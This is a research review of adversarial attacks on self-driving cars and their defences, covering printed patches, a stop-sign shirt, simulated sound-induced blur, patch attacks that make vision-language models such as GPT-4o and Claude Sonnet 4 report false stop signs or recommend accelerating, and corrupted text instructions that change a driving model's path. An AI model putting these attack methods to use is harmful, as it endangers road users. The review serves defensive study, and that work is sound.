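There appears to be no public record of anyone using an adversarial patch or a sound attack against a car in ordinary traffic. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a car that runs a stop sign leaves little trace of why, and an investigator would have to find the printed patch and suspect that it was the cause.

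The nearest case was in 2024, when Jason Carr, a content creator in Arizona, filmed Waymo's cars stopping for him while he wore a shirt with a picture of a stop sign. Carscoops reports that some viewers thought the cars had stopped because he seemed about to step into the road. A car still stopped when he repeated the trick from the pavement. At night the cars stopped only some of the time, possibly because the shirt reflected less light than a real sign. Carr suspected that the cars identified him as a construction worker holding a stop sign, in which case stopping was a cautious choice. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, classes the case as a hazard because no harm was reported.

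Carr's shirt carried an ordinary picture, so making it required no neural network or knowledge of Waymo's software. It was what researchers call an appearing attack, and it changed what a driverless car did. Carr chose which videos to post, so they do not show how often such a shirt works.

People who want to disrupt robotaxis have used even simpler methods. In 2023 a group called Safe Street Rebel urged people in San Francisco to put traffic cones on the hoods of empty robotaxis, which Fortune (2023) describes as a viral prank. In November 2026 police in Denver were dealing with a man who pulled in front of Waymo's cars, boxed them in with cones and threw eggs at them. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he egged the cars seven times in October alone, which cost the company about $2,000. The district attorney's office did not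 press charges because it saw no damage and therefore no crime.

A traffic cone stops a robotaxi more cheaply and reliably than a poster with a computed pattern, so someone who only wants to block traffic has little reason to use an appearing attack. This doesn't apply to hiding attacks, because a cone can't make a car run a stop sign.

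## Attacks on models that drive straight from camera images, from 2020

In a car with a separate tracker and planner, a patch has to mislead the detector long enough for the error to pass through both. Since about 2020, researchers have also attacked driving models that replace those stages with one neural network. In simulators, printed patterns have made such models stop in the road, and blur like that from a sound attack has made them crash. Patterns meant to steer a car out of its lane failed because simple hand-written rules overrode the network. None of these closed-loop studies hid a stop sign to test whether the car would run it.

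### From pixels to a path

An end-to-end driving model often learns from recordings of good driving, without being told which objects matter. This can be an advantage, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020). A conventional system reduces the scene to boxes around known objects, so its planner never receives anything the boxes leave out. In the survey's example, a person who sees a ball roll into the road slows down in case a child runs after it. A network trained on whole images could learn to do the same, but a planner that receives only object positions could not.

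The same design removes some safeguards. The tracker in Shen and colleagues' chain follows a hand-written rule that keeps a stop sign through 39 missed frames. An end-to-end model that uses several frames may learn some memory, but no rule fixes how long it lasts. If a pattern changes what the network computes from the current image, the planned path can change in the same step.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, examined nine open-source models from the CARLA Leaderboard, a competition for driving software in the CARLA simulator. Some output steering, throttle and brake values directly. Six predict waypoints, the points the car should pass through next, and a conventional controller converts these into steering, throttle and brake values.

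Vision-language models combine an image network with a large language model, so they can describe a road scene and recommend an action in words. They can also explain the reasoning behind their decisions, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Vision-language-action models also output a path.

Many of these systems keep hand-written checks between the network and the wheels. One is the PID controller, a standard formula that turns the gap e between the wanted direction and the current one into a steering command:

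command = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of recent values of e) + K₃ × (latest change in e)

Engineers choose the three constants K. The command depends on recent values as well as the current one, so the wheel may not turn far if the wanted direction is wrong only briefly.

Two of the leaderboard models, TCP and NEAT, also compare the waypoints with the planned route. If the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target, the software ignores them and steers towards the target. A third, Interfuser, has a safety controller that limits the final commands.

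Developers still add separate checks to learned driving models. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a model with a separate detector that brakes when the model fails to slow down. In early simulator runs, most of the model's at-fault collisions were with slower or stationary vehicles ahead that it never planned to brake for.

### The driving score

Many closed-loop studies in CARLA use the leaderboard's own measure, the driving score:

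driving score = R × P

R is the percentage of the route that the car completes. P starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a penalty: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

Very different failures can get the same score. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway and harms nobody. Running a stop sign lowers the score less than any other infraction, so a model can ignore stop signs and still rank well. The infraction counts are therefore a better guide to danger than the score.

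### Simulated blur in a closed loop

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) used this score to test three attacks on two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser. One attack imitated Poltergeist, the sound attack on image stabilizers, by blurring the camera images in software. Another imitated electromagnetic interference with the camera's circuits, and the third digitally added patterns that a detector would mistake for objects. The team attacked only the cameras, not lidar or the other sensors. Each model drove the same 1,130-metre route through dense traffic at 20 steps a second. The table gives the results for blur.

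| Model | Frames blurred | Driving score | Route completed | Collisions | Red lights run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | none | 100 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Transfuser | 1 in 11 | 36 | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| Transfuser | 1 in 4 | 18 | 100% | 3 | 0 |
| Transfuser | all | 0.13 | 64.8% | 11 | 3 |
| Interfuser | none | 74.2 | 74.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Interfuser | 1 in 11 | 70 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Interfuser | 1 in 4 | 26.1 | 74.7% | 1 | 1 |
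| Interfuser | all | 1.5 | 9.2% | 2 | 1 |

The paper's summary reports drops in driving score of up to 99%, and constant blur did lower Transfuser's score by that much. With every fourth frame blurred, Transfuser had three collisions and a penalty of 0.18, so it must have hit one pedestrian and two vehicles (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6). Interfuser's penalty of 0.35 in the same test means it hit a pedestrian and ran a red light. Neither model ran a stop sign under blur, but the route may not have had any.

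Strong interference in every frame lowered Transfuser's score almost as much, to 0.26, but in this case the car got stuck after about three metres of the route, with no infraction counted.

The most surprising results came from blurring one frame in eleven. Transfuser hit two vehicles even though ten clear frames, or half a second, separated the blurred ones. A tracker with Apollo's settings would have kept every object through each blurred frame, because it drops an object only after six misses in a row.

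However, the study gives one result for each setting, on one route, and chance could explain a difference of one or two infractions. Sahu and colleagues note that CARLA runs vary and that a small change in one command can alter everything that follows. For example, Interfuser scored a perfect 100 in three of the nine interference settings, although it had scored only 74 with no attack, when it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The damage from constant blur is far too large to be explained by this variation, but the damage from one blurred frame in eleven might be due to chance.

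Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's safety controller for its smaller losses. That fits the results for occasional blur, but the controller did not save the car when every frame was blurred. The controller relies on the objects and traffic rules that the network predicts, so distorted images probably corrupt its checks too. Accurate lidar data did not save either car. In a network that combines camera and lidar input, lidar is only one source of evidence and cannot apply the brakes on its own.

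The simulated sound attack blurred the images from three cameras at once, which would be hard to do with real sound. Production driving cameras may also lack the stabilizers that such an attack depends on.

### Patches that stop a car but can't steer it

Researchers have used markings on the road and billboards to attack end-to-end models, beginning with Boloor and colleagues in 2020. According to Wong and colleagues, those studies used a model written for an older version of CARLA, whereas newer models add controllers and rules to the network. Wong and colleagues therefore attacked three complete leaderboard entries, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code. All three steer by camera images without lidar. The attacker knew the network's weights but nothing about the controllers and rules around it. The team tested the attacks on a straight road and a right turn in a simulated town,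 where all three models normally drove without an infraction.

The first goal was to make the car stop on the straight road. TCP kept driving with no patch, with a patch of random noise, and with a patch computed without allowing for the simulator's lighting. A patch that allowed for lighting and colour stopped the car in all three trials. Similar patches also stopped NEAT and Rails.

The second goal was to make TCP and NEAT steer wrongly, and every patch failed at first. On the straight road, the patch turned TCP's waypoints to the left, but the steering command hardly changed. The team then bypassed the network and fed in a constant left turn. Neither car left its lane, because the GPS rule replaced the false direction with the true one. When the team switched off each model's rules, the patch succeeded against TCP but still failed against NEAT, probably because of the PID controller.

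Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in that town. They also cite earlier work showing that such rules can cause mistakes in normal driving.

The rule checks only direction, so it doesn't react when the waypoints bunch up in front of the car and bring it to a halt. This explains the difference between the two goals. A car that stops for no reason can be hit from behind, but it will not run a stop sign. The test shows the same imbalance as the tests on production cars, where creating false signs worked more often than hiding real ones, though for a different reason.

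### Shirts that resemble a stop sign

*Dynamic Deception* (2026), in which one simulated pedestrian with a patterned shirt never stopped the car, also tested two pedestrians who each wore half of the pattern. The researchers first had to find a model that obeys stop signs. Of the driving models they checked, from a collection that supports 27, only SimLingo came to a full stop at a sign and drove on where there was none. They suggest that the leaderboard's mild penalty for running stop signs may have taught the others to ignore them. If so, hiding a stop sign from most of these models would not show that an attack works, because they might run the sign anyway.

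The pattern was a picture of a red flower that the team had altered to make the detector YOLO v5 report a stop sign. The car approached a junction where the team had removed the real sign. The table gives the number of runs out of ten in which the car came to a full stop while reporting a stop sign.

| What the shirts showed | One pedestrian, standing or moving | Two pedestrians standing | Two pedestrians moving |
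|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain flower | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with computed pattern | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The pattern worked only when both pedestrians walked alongside the car, which kept the shirts in view for longer. This supports the finding from modular systems that an error has to last to affect the car. SimLingo has no separate tracker with a fixed threshold, but a few false reports still weren't enough to stop it.

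The results are much weaker evidence that the computed pattern mattered. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.65 for five stops against three and 0.14 for five against one, so chance could easily produce either gap. SimLingo also reported about as many stop signs per run with the plain flower (23.0) as with the computed pattern (22.3), whereas on YOLO v5 the pattern had succeeded in 32.6% of cases and the plain flower in 0.7%. The computed changes apparently did not transfer to SimLingo, which may have reacted to a large red shape at a junction where it was already prone to report a stop sign. Even with no pedestrians and no sign, it reported one an average of six times per run.

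The same paper describes an earlier attack in which a pattern on a pedestrian's clothes made Transfuser speed up and hit the person. In that test the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car, which the researchers consider unrealistic.

### Planners that choose from a list

Some newer end-to-end models score a fixed list of possible paths and choose the best. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, argue that this final choice is a weak point. If a safe path scores 8.2 and a path into the car ahead scores 8.1, a pattern that shifts the difference by slightly more than 0.1 toward the second path makes the model choose it, even though the network's internal representation of the scene has barely changed. The four planners they attacked have no check after the scoring step to reject a dangerous path.

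The team had full access to the planners. They computed one universal patch for each planner and pasted it digitally onto vehicles in recorded driving scenes. The table shows how often the planner's chosen path led to an at-fault collision or an unsafe time to collision, meaning the car would come within too few seconds of hitting something.

| Planner | Unsafe time, no patch | Unsafe time, random patch | Unsafe time, computed patch | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, computed patch |
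|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 4.9% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 1.3% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.5% | 9.3% | 10.9% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.7% | 2.6% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The patch had a large effect on DiffusionDrive and very little on GTRS-DP, but GTRS-DP was vulnerable to another attack. When the team made faint changes to the whole front camera image, different for each frame, GTRS-DP's collision rate rose from 11.3% to 50.7%, the highest of the four. An attacker on the road can't alter the image this way, so the patch figures are more relevant to printed patterns.

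The study's attack success rate reflects these differences poorly. It was 51% to 69% for the computed patches and 42% to 55% for random ones, even though the random patches did almost no harm.

These tests used scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, and were not closed-loop. Other road users don't react, and the planner's choice doesn't change the next image. A planner that chose a bad path in one frame might have corrected it in the next or drifted into a worse position.

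### Answers to questions and advice about driving

The patch studies on vision-language models measure what the model writes, which is further removed from driving. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested general chat models not built for driving. They added a faint patch covering about 1% of the image to each of 992 photographs from a driving dataset and asked each model to describe the object most likely to influence the car's next decision. An attack counted as successful if the answer matched a false stop sign. This happened in 40.3% of cases with GPT-4o, 26.1% with GPT-4.1 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4, and never without a patch.

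Those models are now more than a year old. GPT-4o also judged whether an attack had succeeded. The team computed a separate patch for each photograph, whereas a poster on a street has to work from every position as a car approaches. They also tried real patches in ten street scenes. The study shows that a small pattern can change a model's answer about a picture, but no car acted on the answers.

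In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested three models designed for driving, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in two CARLA scenes. In one, a car approached a pedestrian on a crossing at 30 km/h, with a patch on the advertising panel of a bus shelter. In the other, the car drove past a billboard at 85 km/h, with a concrete barrier on the car's right. The black-box attack succeeded in a frame if the model recommended the dangerous action, which was to accelerate in the first scene and to turn right in the second.

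| Model | Crossing | Motorway | Both scenes | Both, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 3.8% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 5.1% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% | 6.3% |

The longest unbroken run of bad advice averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, or three to four seconds at the team's sampling rate of two frames a second. That is longer than the two seconds for which Shen and colleagues' tracker would keep track of a lost sign. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring agreement across several frames would not stop the attack.

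A model's output could also mention the danger and still give the wrong advice. At the crossing, LeapVAD's output mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames with the patch and recommended accelerating in 68.4%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6% of frames. In a modular car, a fixed rule would make the planner brake once it received the pedestrian's position. In LeapVAD, the link between detecting a pedestrian and braking is learned, and an attack can break it.

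The researchers call their experiments closed-loop, but their published results are counts of recommendations per frame and include no collisions. They compare a scene with the patch to one without it. An ordinary advertisement in the same place would have been a stricter control.

A different kind of attack suggests that what a model writes is a poor guide to how it drives. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the text instructions, but not the camera images, given to NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which write out their reasoning and then plan a path. In closed-loop runs of 50 recorded scenes, the attack changed the path in up to 72% of cases, but changes in the written reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in the path. Sometimes the reasoning changed and the car drove as before, or the car went wrong while its reasoning stayed nearly the same.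 If the same holds for attacks on the image, Fernandez and colleagues' success rates could be higher or lower than the rate at which a car would accelerate or swerve.

### What the simulators leave out

CARLA's daytime lighting washed out the colours of Wong and colleagues' patches, so the team turned off lighting effects on the patches. Hingun and colleagues' tests on pasted patches showed that leaving out lighting can inflate success rates, so the stopping results may overstate how well a printed patch would work in sun or shade.

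People configure CARLA's traffic scenarios by hand, and these can also differ from real conditions, as Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DriveE2E*. A model trained in such traffic may respond differently on a real street, with or without a patch. Fernandez and colleagues likewise accept that CARLA can't capture everything on a real road and call for tests on a closed course.

End-to-end models also make many mistakes with no attacker present. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (September 2026) reports closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, a simulator based on recorded scenes. The model had an at-fault close encounter rate of 11.0%, the same as Alpamayo 1.5, and an off-road rate of 12.0%. With failure rates like these, it's impossible to tell what a patch did from ten runs with it and none without. To account for this, Teymoorianfard and colleagues measured how far each attacked run strayed from the recorded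 path and subtracted how far the model had strayed in the same scene without an attack. The studies of blur and of patterned shirts also ran the models without an attack, but too few times to separate small effects from chance.

Most of the closed-loop evidence on camera attacks comes from tests on older models. TCP, NEAT, Rails, Transfuser and Interfuser all come from research groups and date from 2021 to 2023. None of these tests used an end-to-end model in a production car.

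### More or less exposed than modular cars

*Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) argued that end-to-end systems are more robust than a chain of modules because they use only one or a few networks. Later attack results only partly support this.

The strongest evidence on the other side is that Transfuser and Interfuser crashed under constant blur even though their lidar data was correct. In a modular car, lidar can trigger braking on its own if the designers allow it. The result from blurring one frame in eleven also supports this side, but only tentatively, because it comes from a single run.

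End-to-end models are harder to attack in other respects. *Dynamic Deception* reports one of the few attempts to transfer a pattern from a public detector to an end-to-end model, but the computed part of its flower pattern added little. The patches that clearly worked on leaderboard models and planners required the weights of the target network, which a manufacturer would keep secret. Fernandez and colleagues' black-box patches did not, but their attacker could query the model freely and see its outputs, which is difficult with a car bought from a dealer.

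No study here tested the same patch on a modular car and an end-to-end car on the same simulated street, so a general ranking of the two designs would be a guess. The results do show that the checks around the network can matter more than the network itself. The car running TCP stayed in its lane even when an attack made the network's steering output wrong, but it had no check against a false reason to stop.

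Failures can also be harder to diagnose in end-to-end systems than in modular ones. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) names lack of interpretability as a significant challenge for end-to-end systems. If a modular car runs a stop sign, an engineer can check whether the detector missed the sign, the tracker dropped it or the planner failed to respond to it. An end-to-end model may leave only the images and the path it output. If a patch is visible in those images, the engineer would have to replay the drive without it to find out whether it caused the failure.

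## Defences and what they have been shown to stop

Researchers have published far fewer defences than attacks. Of the 53 papers in Shen and colleagues' 2022 survey, 48 present new attacks and eight present new defences.

Testing a defence on existing patches shows only how well it stops attackers who don't know about it. An attacker who does know can look for a pattern that fools both the network and the defence, called an adaptive attack. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to bypass ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, write that adaptive attacks routinely break defences that come without a proof. Whether a defence has been tested against adaptive attacks is therefore as important as its success rate.

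### Keeping sound out of the motion sensor

A sound attack has to reach the inertial sensor, so the first defence is to block the sound. Zhu and colleagues, who designed the sound-activated patch, suggest surrounding the sensor with metallic microfibre fabric or an engineered sound-blocking material. Li and colleagues, who attacked drone gimbals, point out that insulation adds weight and cost, and that strong sound may still get through.

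The next option is to change how the chip takes its readings. Before each reading, a better filter would remove the vibration that sound causes. Taking readings at random moments would also help, because the errors would tend to cancel instead of adding up in one direction. Both changes have to be made inside the sensor, so they suit future products better than cars already on the road.

A third defence compares the motion sensor's readings with the camera's pictures. If the gyroscope readings indicate a left turn while the pictures show a right turn, one of them must be wrong. Li and colleagues consider this promising because it needs only software and the existing camera, but they warn that an attacker who can manipulate both the sensor and the pictures might keep them in agreement.

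Neither team tested any of these three measures. Li and colleagues did find that limiting the gimbal's turning speed made their attack less successful, but they expect the limit to worsen normal tracking too. A driving camera with no stabilizer doesn't need these measures.

### Cleaning the picture

Another defence uses software to clean the picture before it reaches the detector. Zhu and colleagues tested five methods against their own patch: JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, added noise, a filter that replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbours, and a network trained to remove noise. Strong settings weakened the attack somewhat but also made the detector worse on ordinary pictures, where a filter can blur details such as the digits on a speed limit sign.

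Results from other networks are just as mixed. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) compared nine simple defences on four sign classifiers and two sets of signs. Each defence worsened results for at least one combination of classifier, attack and sign set. On German signs with RP2 patches, JPEG compression raised one classifier's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 9.0.

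More specialized methods look for the patch and cover it or paint over it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine such methods on 11 detectors, using patches that hide people from them. The table gives the average precision for detecting people, out of 100. The last column gives the lowest score for any combination of patch and detector.

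| Defence | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |

The three best methods have almost the same average score but very different lowest scores, and the lowest score matters more if attackers can choose their patch. PAD took about 30 seconds per picture, NAPGuard 459 milliseconds and NutNet 71 milliseconds. A camera that records 20 frames a second leaves 50 milliseconds for each frame, so none of the three could process every frame on the team's hardware. SAC was the fastest of the nine methods but much less effective.

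NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detectors better. Zheng and colleagues therefore object to judging a defence only by how accurately it finds patches. They also filmed 30 printed patches with a phone at distances of up to nine metres. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of head-on, which is roughly how a roadside sign faces an approaching car.

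Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. Methods that use randomness, complex models or properties common to all patches held up relatively well. The scores in the table come from patches made without regard to the defence, so they overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about it.

### Training the network

Developers can train the network on attacked pictures labelled with the right answer, instead of cleaning the picture. This method, called adversarial training, worked well in Hingun and colleagues' benchmark of real road signs, where the attacker had full knowledge of the network. The result is some of the stronger evidence for any defence, although the patches were digital rather than printed.

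Ideally, training would compute a new patch against the current network at every step. *IPG* (2025) explains that this is impractical for detectors because an object can be anywhere in the picture and the patch anywhere on or near it, so there are too many combinations to compute.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tried to make sign classifiers harder to fool without training them on attacked pictures. A vision-language model described the shape, colours and symbols of each type of sign in a sentence, and a text network turned the descriptions and sign names into lists of numbers. They then trained the classifier to bring its internal representation of each picture closer to the numbers for the correct sign. The car needs only the finished classifier, so the method adds no delay.

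Accuracy on pictures with RP2 patches rose by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the classifier and the set of signs. The classifiers still misread 31% to 54% of the patched signs. Gains were larger against shadows cast on a sign, up to 12.5 points.

The team also put two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of its surface. The new classifiers read the sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases, and ordinary ones in 6 of 16. Those 16 cases come from only four photographs, each read by four classifiers. Even if all 16 were independent, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The camera was also less than five metres from the sign, and a car at city speed would have had to brake before getting that close.

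The attacker in these tests made the patterns using other networks. MohajerAnsari and colleagues did not test attackers with direct access to the new classifier, leaving that to future work.

### A guarantee from masking twice

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof, so their guarantees don't depend on guessing what an adaptive attacker might try. The best-known one for patches is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which covers parts of the picture with blank masks and compares an ordinary classifier's answers for the masked versions. This is difficult because it isn't clear in advance where the patch is or which answers to trust.

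Suppose a picture of a stop sign is divided into 12 vertical strips and the patch is at most two strips wide. The defence uses three masks, each five strips wide: mask A covers strips 1 to 5, mask B covers 5 to 9 and mask C covers 8 to 12. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, at least one mask covers all of it. For example, a patch on strips 5 and 6 is only partly under A but entirely under B. In general, if masks are m strips wide and start at most s strips apart, at least one of them completely covers any patch up to m − s + 1 strips wide, which here is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2.

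First, the defender runs the classifier on the clean picture under each mask and each pair of masks: A, B, C, A+B, A+C and B+C. If the output is "stop" all six times, the picture counts as certified.

Now an attacker puts a patch on strips 2 and 3. The software classifies the picture under each mask. Under A, the patch is covered, so the classifier receives exactly the same picture as in the earlier test and answers "stop". Under B and C the patch is visible, so the attacker may be able to choose the answers. The software then follows three rules:

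1. If all three answers agree, it returns that answer. They can agree only on "stop", because that is the answer under A.
2. If they disagree, it finds the most common answer and checks each mask that gave a different one. It adds every mask in turn to that mask and accepts the answer only if it never changes. Suppose B and C both give "speed limit 45", so that A is the exception. The software tries A alone, A+B and A+C. The patch is covered each time, so the answer is always "stop", and the software returns "stop".
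3. If no exception passes this check, it returns the most common answer. Suppose B gives "stop" and only C gives "speed limit 45". Adding A to C covers the patch and brings back "stop", so C's answer fails the check and the software returns "stop".

None of these rules can select a wrong answer. A wrong answer can't be unanimous, because A gives the right one. It can't pass the check in the second rule, because adding A changes it back to the right answer. It can't be selected as the most common answer, because A would then be an exception, and its answer always passes the check.

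The proof holds for any pattern in any position, even if the attacker knows the classifier and the defence completely. It doesn't cover pictures that fail the six tests, or patches larger than the defender planned for. The test also requires the correct label, so developers can run it on labelled pictures but not on a sign that a car encounters on the road. The share of pictures that pass is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will read any particular sign correctly.

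### What the guarantee costs

Xiang and colleagues used 36 masks in a six-by-six grid on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Without the defence, their best classifier was right on 84.8% of pictures. The table shows its results with the defence, which the team set up separately for each patch size.

| Size of one square patch | Correct, no attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the picture | 84.1% | 66.4% |
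| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 8% | not stated | 46.1% |
| 25% | above 80% | 20.5% |

The defence lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures only slightly, but it is slow. With 36 masks it took 672 milliseconds per picture, during which a car at 25 miles per hour travels 7.5 metres. A faster version took 79 milliseconds, but the share of pictures it certified fell to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masks in parallel on several processors, or checking only some of the frames. The guarantee is also harder to obtain when the same area is divided between two patches. In a test on 500 pictures, the defence certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the picture and 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each.

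Traffic signs were much harder to certify than general photographs. Saxena and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to German road signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With ordinary training, it certified 1.7% of the signs on a small network and 4.8% on a larger one. A sign's meaning often depends on a small symbol in the middle, which a single mask can cover. On the small network, masks near the edge caused errors on about 3% of signs, compared with 50% to 59% for masks over the centre. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit signs, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the digits are hidden.

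Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs partly covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, especially over the centre. The certified share rose to 53.5% on the small network and 60.0% on the larger one. On unattacked signs, the larger network with the defence was correct 93.7% of the time, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary network without it, so it made about eight times as many mistakes.

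In a test with computed patches, the defended network read 85.7% of the signs correctly. These patches were designed to fool the undefended network, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better. The proof guarantees at least 60.0% accuracy for patches of that size. All the patches were digital.

Patch size is the main reason not to rely on these percentages on real roads. MohajerAnsari and colleagues put two printed bars on their sign, covering about 19% of its surface. Saxena and colleagues planned for a single patch covering roughly an eighth of that share. Larger masks could in principle cover such stickers, but they would hide so much of the sign that the defence would probably certify very few signs.

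### Masking for detectors

PatchCleanser protects a classifier, so it can't help if a patch hides a sign from the detector. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a 2023 survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, covers 17 certified defences, two of which work on detectors.

DetectorGuard (2021) raises an alarm when it suspects a hidden object, but does not recover the object. An attacker could exploit such a defence by causing constant alarms. ObjectSeeker (2022) tries to recover the hidden object by running the detector on many masked copies of the picture. If a mask covers the whole patch but not too much of the object, the detector can find the object in that copy. Unlike PatchCleanser, ObjectSeeker needs no estimate of the patch's size or shape, and it lowers performance on ordinary pictures by only about 1%.

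ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers attacks that hide objects, but not attacks that create false signs. According to the survey, defences with good results need 10 to 100 times as much computing as an unprotected network. Most certified defences assume one small patch, but a sticker fills more of the picture as the car approaches. None of the guarantees covers the tracker or planner, so there is not yet any proof that a car will stop.

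### Checking across frames and cameras

A sequence of pictures may reveal an attack that a single picture would not. PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues presented in 2023, checks whether an object moves in a way that fits its label. If a patch makes the detector label a pedestrian as a car, the box around the pedestrian still has a pedestrian's shape and movement. The check doesn't depend on how the attacker caused the error. Man and colleagues also tested it against attackers who knew about it, and made these attacks harder by adding the self-driving car's own speed to the check.

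This approach works for altering attacks on moving objects but is less useful for signs. If an attack hides a sign, there is no box to check. If the software mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, or the reverse, movement can't reveal the error because both signs cross the picture in the same way as a car drives past.

End-to-end driving models may not produce bounding boxes. For these, Sahu and colleagues built AD², a small network that examines the raw pictures. It compares pictures from three cameras with overlapping views, since a real object should look consistent in all of them. It also compares two successive frames, since a scene changes little in a twentieth of a second. It then labels the latest pictures as normal or as showing one of the three attacks the team simulated.

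In the CARLA simulator, AD² labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, while the best earlier detector tested was right on 98.1%. AD² was also about 20 times smaller and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. Blur was the easiest of the three attacks to recognize, and all four earlier detectors also caught every blurred sample.

The perfect score on this test is limited evidence because AD² had trained on examples of the same three attacks, produced in the same way, and only the route was different. AD² raised no false alarms on the 1,780 normal samples, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, or around 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. With real cameras, it would also have to distinguish attacks from blur caused by bumps and darkness.

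Sahu and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector. They argue that adapting to it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which would be hard to produce in a noisy environment. This is plausible for sound, but they didn't test it. They suggest that an alarm could switch the car to a backup controller that stops it safely, but leave this to future work. With such a controller, an attacker who only wants to stop the car could succeed by setting off the alarm.

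### Lidar, maps and memory

Lidar can detect an obstacle hidden from the camera, but it can't read a sign. Transfuser and Interfuser still crashed under constant simulated blur, even with correct lidar data.

A map that lists stop signs is the most direct defence against attacks that hide them, and it worked at every speed in Shen and colleagues' simulations. Maps are less useful against false signs. A stop sign that isn't on the map could be a poster or a real sign just put up for roadworks, so the car risks either stopping for a fake sign or running a real one.

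Sign memory has the same problem, because it preserves false signs as well as real ones. Developers could require more evidence before the car stores a sign, but this would make it easier to hide real signs. Suppose the car's approach is divided into five segments, and an attack has an independent 10% chance of succeeding in each. If the car stores a sign after detecting it in one segment, a false sign gets into memory in 41% of approaches, and an attack that hides a real sign succeeds in 0.001%. If the car must detect the sign in at least three segments, both rates are 0.9%.

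Against a stronger attack that succeeds in half of the segments, the three-detection rule lowers the rate of false signs from 96.9% to 50% but raises the rate of hidden signs from 3.1% to 50%, assuming that the segments are independent. Waiting for three detections also leaves the car less distance to brake.

None of the tests described so far involved an attacker who adapted a pattern to defeat lidar, maps or memory. Wang and colleagues tested production cars with patterns from studies that had not considered sign memory. The attacks known to defeat a combination of camera and lidar used specially shaped objects, not flat patches.

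### What the rules require of carmakers

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new types of vehicle in the countries that apply it, which include Japan and the members of the European Union but not the United States. A carmaker must show that it has a system for managing cyber risks. For each type of vehicle, it must assess the risks, take proportionate measures against them and test those measures before approval. Once the cars are on the road, it must watch for attacks, respond to them and report to the authorities at least once a year.

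An annex lists threats that the carmaker has to consider, such as interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. It also lists physical manipulation of a vehicle's systems, including the information that a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. Sound that makes a motion sensor report false movement closely matches this threat.

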